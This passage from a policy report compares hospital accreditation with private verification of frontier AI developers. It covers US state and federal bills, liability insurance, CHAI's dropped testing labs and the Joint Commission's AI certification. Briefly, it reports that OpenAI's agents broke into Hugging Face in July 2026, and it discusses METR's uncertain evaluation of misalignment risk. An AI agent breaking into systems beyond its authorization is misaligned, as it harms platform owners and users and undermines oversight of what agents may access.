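Because there are so few developers, a disparity rate would take years to reveal a poor evaluator. GAO could draw on 500 validation surveys to judge how much the Joint Commission missed, but a red-teaming company might test only eight models in a year. If the company overlooked serious weaknesses in 31 percent of models, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that government testers who repeated all eight tests would find nothing it had missed. But with so few models, the government would not need to sample. It could retest every model before release,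 which no agency could do for every hospital.

Having few clients also makes it harder for an evaluator to stay independent. The Joint Commission accredits thousands of hospitals, so losing one has little effect on its income. An evaluator with four clients might lose a quarter of its income if one left, so it would have a much stronger reason to keep that client happy.

A more basic problem is that repeat tests are useful only if the second tester can find what the first one missed. State inspectors can recognize a missing emergency light, but AI evaluators are less sure of their methods. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did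 not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but it was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. The review covered misalignment, and tests for bioweapon risk may be more reliable. But if government testers used equally uncertain methods, their agreement with a private evaluator could mean that both had missed the same problem.

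Evaluators may also depend on developers for more than fees. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated the incident. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the inquiry used about $400,000 worth of free computing services from OpenAI. METR did the work with a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. A hospital surveyor has no comparable need for the hospital's products, though this reliance does not show that METR was lenient toward OpenAI.

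### From California's liability shield to a voluntary scheme

US legislators have mostly taken up the idea as independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government designates to assess AI developers or systems. California's SB 813 (February 2025) would originally have given developers protection from lawsuits over harm if they met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state attorney general, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. This protection was the closest equivalent to deemed status, because a private body's finding would have changed the developer's legal position.

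The bill changed considerably in 2026. The Senate passed it 31 to 7 on January 27, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *California AI Standards and Safety Commission*, which is named after the new body in the revised bill. A California Assembly committee analyzed a later version, under which a verification organization could audit an AI system for compliance with state law or against an "advanced safety standard."

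Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, although AI Frontiers wrote that it had failed. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary and mentions neither a liability shield nor a commission (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The state's Government Operations Agency will run the scheme, with help from working groups on safety standards, and has until January 1, 2028 to certify verification organizations. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

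Hospital accreditation is voluntary too, but Medicare payments give hospitals a strong reason to seek it. Without the shield, a California developer seems to gain mainly a credential. The credential could still have some value, since Hadfield and Freedman expect verification by a licensed organization to help a developer defend itself in court.

Other legislators have offered developers greater legal benefits for verification or sought to require outside review. Connecticut's pilot program allows up to five verification organizations, whose certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. An Ohio bill would have courts presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Illinois went further in July 2026, requiring major frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the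 US House the same month, is closer to a regulatory market because it would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organizations that report to federal officials. Virginia has ordered its Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a legislative body unrelated to the hospital accreditor, to study the idea.

Anthropic has circulated a bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026. Evaluators would not need a license under the bill, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.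 In Hadfield and Clark's model, the government disciplines private regulators mainly by threatening to take away their licenses. Without that threat, the government would have less control over evaluators under Anthropic's bill than CMS has over the Joint Commission.

### Verifiers or insurers?

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, who would then have a financial reason to go easy on them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks has to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a financial reason to judge them accurately. Insurers may also invest in safety where their customers would not. In LawAI's example, a fire insurer that covers a whole street gains more from making one house fire-resistant than the homeowner does, because the neighbors' houses are also safer.

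But insurers do not yet have the information they need. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers cannot see which AI models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the safety controls that customers describe exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers would also have no financial reason to worry about damage beyond what their policies cover, and a biological attack could cause far more damage than any policy would cover.

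Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurance cannot work until governments make clear who is liable for harm from AI. They also say that verification organizations, not developers, would design and run the tests, and that the government could revoke the license of any that lost its independence. Control over the tests is a limited safeguard, because hospitals can take their business elsewhere even though the Joint Commission writes its own standards and sends its own surveyors. If another verifier had the necessary expertise, revocation could be a better safeguard for AI than it has been for hospitals, because only a handful of developers would have to switch.

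The two approaches could also work together. Hadfield and Freedman suggest that insurers could charge verified developers less, and verification would give insurers some of the information they lack. If the insurer chose the verifier, the developer would no longer choose who evaluates it. The insurer would still want to keep the developer as a customer, but it would lose money if the verifier missed a serious danger.

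## What happened when the accreditation model was applied to AI in hospitals?

Private bodies have tried two ways of checking AI in American hospitals. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US nonprofit whose members include health systems and technology companies, writes guidance for medical AI and wanted a national network of laboratories to test AI tools. It gave up the network in early 2025. The Joint Commission certifies hospitals that manage their AI tools responsibly, and the first health system earned the certification in July 2026.

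### The plan for testing laboratories

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the United States had no public, nationwide way to evaluate medical AI objectively or to keep assessing it once doctors were using it. The paper proposed a network of private or academic "assurance laboratories" that would test medical AI tools for hospitals and developers. The laboratories would follow shared best practices and circulate reports on how each model performed over time, at different sites and for different groups of patients.

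According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance*, a public-private partnership would launch the network, and regulators could use the laboratories to put their guidance into practice. Two of the nine authors were federal officials: Troy Tazbaz of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health information technology. Another author, Brian Anderson, had helped found CHAI in 2021 and became its first chief executive.

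The authors also considered laboratories run by the government, by companies or by individual hospitals. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* argues that small hospitals could not afford their own laboratories and that it would be ethically awkward for large AI developers to run them.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, the plan borrowed from regulated industries in which independent assessors test products against safety standards. In that respect it was closer to product testing than to hospital accreditation, where surveyors inspect an organization. But CHAI also planned to certify the laboratories, a role like that of CMS, the agency that approves hospital accreditors. Unlike CMS, CHAI was a private body, and its members included companies whose products the laboratories might test.

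CHAI relaunched as a nonprofit in March 2024. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reported that Anderson expected about 30 laboratories that year and promised to publish report cards on AI models in a public registry. When about 80 people from member organizations met in Las Vegas in October, they were still asking who the laboratories' main customers would be, who would pay for the tests, and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Anderson was telling reporters at the time that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

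The Biden administration was enthusiastic but vague. In September 2024 the deputy health secretary, Andrea Palm, announced plans to launch a national network of laboratories, but Anderson said he had no idea what the announcement meant. In a plan published days before President Trump took office in January 2025, the department said only that it might consider rules to encourage private validation of AI. A laboratory's approval would not have given a hospital or developer anything like deemed status.

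### Why CHAI dropped the network

Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the plan collapsed near the start of Trump's second term, after conversations with health systems. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals told him it was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI had assumed that doctors and nurses would most want tools tested before their hospitals bought them, but it concluded that they cared more about monitoring tools already in use. Anderson now calls the laboratories a misstep.

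In May 2025 CHAI did certify one service that resembled a laboratory. It was a partnership between the company BeeKeeperAI and two medical schools, Mount Sinai's in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta, to test models for chronic heart failure. The schools supplied patient records without identifying details, and a developer could run its model on them inside BeeKeeperAI's secure software. This protected both the patients' data and the developer's design.

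Under the arrangement, the developer would pay for the test. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reported that the price would depend on the complexity of the model, the data it needed and the time the test took. The developer could also decide whether to publish the results. At the launch, no developer had a model being tested or waiting to be tested. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, said many startups were not ready, and another validation could "create waves" for those that had begun to sell a product.

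Hospitals also pay for their own inspections, but Medicare gives them a strong reason to do so. A developer with a product already on sale had much less to gain from a voluntary test, and a bad result could drive customers away. One service's opening day is weak evidence about demand, but developers would have had the same incentives with any laboratory in the network. BeeKeeperAI also had a conflict of interest, since Mount Sinai was one of its investors. CHAI's certification dealt with conflicts through disclosures and agreements.

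In June 2025 CHAI announced four more partner companies. They mostly sold software that helps a hospital manage and supervise its AI tools but does not provide an independent evaluation of them. By February 2026 CHAI was renaming the program and had told its partners to stop calling themselves certified.

### The dispute over who would control the tests

CHAI's founding partners included Microsoft, Amazon and Google as well as large health systems, and critics feared that these organizations would shape tests that their smaller competitors had to pass. At a House hearing in May 2024, Republican representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture". The next month, Republican lawmakers warned the FDA against handing its work to organizations that did not guarantee small businesses a place in their governance. Tazbaz and Tripathi, who had been nonvoting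 members, resigned from CHAI's board in July. An executive at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, made a similar complaint on their behalf.

The Trump administration adopted this criticism in October 2025. In the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary accused the previous administration of "regulatory outsourcing" to CHAI and its large technology backers. They said the health department would not let any private group act as a regulator with implied government backing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* reported that health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had warned of a "regulatory cartel".

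Anderson replied that CHAI had nothing to do with regulation and that nobody had to join or submit a product. He told Gizmodo, in *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*, that about 700 of CHAI's 3,000 members were startups and that each company had only one seat in a working group. CHAI asked developers for a "model card", a short description of a model's data and methods that did not require them to reveal trade secrets.

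These replies answer only part of the complaint. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also had guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reported to CHAI's directors, so counting startups does not show who had the most influence. O'Neill's claim that CHAI could regulate startups was wrong, since it could not keep any product off the market. His weaker claim, that startups felt they had to join, is plausible because CHAI's members include many of the hospitals that startups want as customers. Congress accepted a similar conflict of interest in 1965, when it relied on an accreditor that the hospitals' trade association helped to govern.

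By Anderson's account, CHAI had dropped the laboratories months before the attacks of October 2025, so the attacks cannot have caused that decision. The change of administration may still have mattered, since the plan had counted on a federal partner. Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the dispute, though Anderson said that no health care providers did. In Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*, O'Neill again objected that CHAI had made itself a middleman between industry and government. He said companies were free to organize, but he did not want people to mistake CHAI for the regulator.

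### What the Joint Commission certifies

CHAI had found another partner by then. On June 11, 2025, Joint Commission (2025) announced that the two organizations would write guidance together and develop a certification. They released the guidance in September. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* asks health care organizations to act in seven areas:

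- **Governance:** set up formal oversight of AI under someone with technical expertise, and keep the hospital's board informed.
- **Privacy and transparency:** protect patients' data, tell patients "when appropriate" that AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent where relevant.
- **Data security:** encrypt data, restrict access and limit what vendors may do with it.
- **Quality monitoring:** keep testing tools after introducing them, most often those that influence clinical decisions.
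- **Incident reporting:** report safety problems voluntarily and confidentially to an independent organization.
- **Risk and bias:** ask vendors about known limitations, and check how tools perform for the hospital's own patients.
- **Training:** teach staff how to use each tool and where it can fail.

Much of the guidance is open to interpretation. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen note in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the words "appropriate" and "relevant" don't settle, for example, whether every radiologist's report would need a notice about AI.

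The voluntary certification followed on June 1, 2026, days after CHAI published eight playbooks with more practical advice. The certification regroups the guidance into five areas. Hospitals can apply even if the Joint Commission does not accredit them. An applicant must show that it has a governance structure, protects its data, keeps a register of its AI tools and tracks changes to them. It must also monitor the tools' safety, look for bias and train its staff.

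Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health network in New Jersey, announced on July 29 that it was the first to be certified. In Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), the network's chief digital officer, Joel Klein, compared the review to the patient tracing in a hospital survey. He said the reviewer picked an AI tool from the network's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor's contract, the data used to evaluate it and the network's risk assessment. The reviewer then asked staff how they used the tool, and an emergency nurse said she treated its output as one more data point, like a white blood cell count. Klein was describing a review that his own organization had passed.

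The certificate covers how a hospital manages AI. It does not validate any AI product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The guidance gives the example of a tool developed with data from mostly young, healthy patients, which may make more mistakes with older ones. An assurance laboratory could discover this by running the tool on older patients' records. A Joint Commission reviewer would check whether the hospital had asked about the training data and tested the tool on its own patients, but would not repeat the test. A hospital could therefore follow a sound process, earn the certificate and still use a tool that works badly.

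The Joint Commission's approach can also catch problems that laboratory testing would miss. I. Glenn Cohen, who co-wrote *New Guidance* with two others, said in the Harvard Gazette article *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* that the same tool can give very different results in different hospitals, depending on their staff, training and resources. A test on stored records cannot show whether nurses follow a tool's advice blindly or ignore it.

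### Is the Joint Commission regulating hospital AI?

So far, the Joint Commission has not regulated AI. Its AI guidance and certification are voluntary, and neither carries deemed status, so a hospital that ignores them loses no Medicare money. In December 2025 Palmieri and colleagues wrote that the Joint Commission had not yet added the guidance to its accreditation requirements, and it does not appear to have done so since. The hospital standards that took effect in January 2026 follow Medicare's conditions more closely, and the Joint Commission launched the AI certification five months later as a separate program.

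The guidance will probably influence future accreditation, according to a commentary in National Law Review, and Cohen also sees it as a possible step in that direction. An AI requirement in the accreditation standards would apply to most American hospitals at once. But Medicare would still not require it, and a hospital that found it too burdensome could switch to another accreditor or ask for a state inspection.

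The courts may give the guidance some legal force before then. Advice from respected organizations can influence whether judges find that a hospital or doctor took reasonable care. Palmieri and colleagues suggest that a doctor sued over an AI error could cite the guidance to argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the tool. A hospital that could not afford to follow the guidance might have trouble defending itself, although courts may take its limited resources into account.

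URAC, a health care accreditor that competes with the Joint Commission, launched an AI program in 2025 that covers developers as well as users. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) lists the first three recipients: a population health company, an AI consultancy and a specialty pharmacy. The review led the consultancy, RediMinds, to write rules on what data its employees may enter into public chatbots. None of the three is a hospital, so URAC's program and the Joint Commission's may not yet be competing for the same customers. If they do compete, either could attract customers by requiring less of them, because no government agency sets a minimum standard for either program.

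### Can hospitals test the tools themselves?

The certification relies on hospitals to do the checking, and many have not done it. Among US hospitals that used AI, 61 percent had tested it for accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had tested it for bias. Palmieri and colleagues took these figures from *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, Health Affairs, January 2025). The figures are older than the guidance, so they don't measure its effect. They also count a cursory test the same as a thorough one.

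Cost is a large part of the problem. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and people at major health systems told Cohen that properly vetting one complex algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000. That is many times what a small hospital paid the Joint Commission for accreditation in 2005, even after adjusting for inflation.

The Joint Commission loosened its requirements with small hospitals in mind. It had considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI committee, but William Walders, its chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that in some hospitals the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler. The guidance now lets hospitals decide how to organize their oversight and which tools it covers, and it allows them to get monitoring from vendors. Small hospitals can therefore earn the certificate, but they may rely on the vendor's own evidence that a tool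 works.

Palmieri and colleagues think it wasteful for thousands of hospitals to repeat the same evaluations. They note that state licensing boards do much of the work of assessing doctors' competence, so each hospital does not have to start from scratch, and that no such body exists for AI. Shared laboratories could do some of the evaluation, but small hospitals would still need a way to check a tool on their own patients. BeeKeeperAI's service let a developer learn how its model performed on records from Mount Sinai and Morehouse, but a rural hospital that wanted to know how the model performed locally had to arrange its own test.
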